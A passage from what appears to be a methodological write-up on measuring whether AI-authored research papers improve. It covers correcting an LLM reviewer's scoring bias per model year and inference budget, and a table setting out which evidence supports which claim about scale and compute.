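| Reviewer's true mean error | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
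| Corrected with the 2026 error only | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Corrected with each year's own error | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Separate corrections are needed even when a judge's overall agreement with experts is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can grade 90% of each model's answers correctly and still overstate one model's accuracy by 10 percentage points while understating another's by 10. A real difference of almost 20 points could then disappear or reverse.

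The error can also grow with the budget, since choosing among more experiments favours those that the evaluator overrates. It may also depend on the combination of year and budget, for example if only the newest models can present a lucky result convincingly, so the experts score papers from all 12 combinations. If the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the mean error estimated from the 20 papers in one combination has a standard error of 0.22, which is rough. The standard error is 0.13 for a whole year (60 papers) and 0.11 for a whole budget (80 papers).

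### Which evidence supports which claim

The planned study could test whether extra inference compute improves papers, with the help of the writing-only versions described earlier. It couldn't show that larger models caused any improvement over time, because its author models differ in much more than size. For that, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same data and in the same way, and the group would have to run them through the same pipeline.

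| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Scores rose | The same ideas for every author model and budget; the same reviewers for every paper; stable anchor scores; failed runs counted by a rule set in advance; for a claim about releases, enough author models and an analysis that doesn't treat papers by one model as independent |
| Experts would agree | Blind expert scores for a random sample from every generation and budget; a rise that remains after correcting each group with its own error |
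| Soundness improved | Fewer serious faults when experts check the code and logs, and main results that hold up when someone repeats the experiments; if the claim rests on LLM scores, also a rise that survives rewriting and equal penalties for planted flaws in old and new papers |
| Larger scale caused the improvement | Author models that differ only in size or training compute, run with equal inference budgets, with better papers according to experts |
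| More inference compute caused the improvement | The same author model and ideas at several budgets; a larger gain from extra experiments than from spending the same compute on writing; expert scores at every budget |
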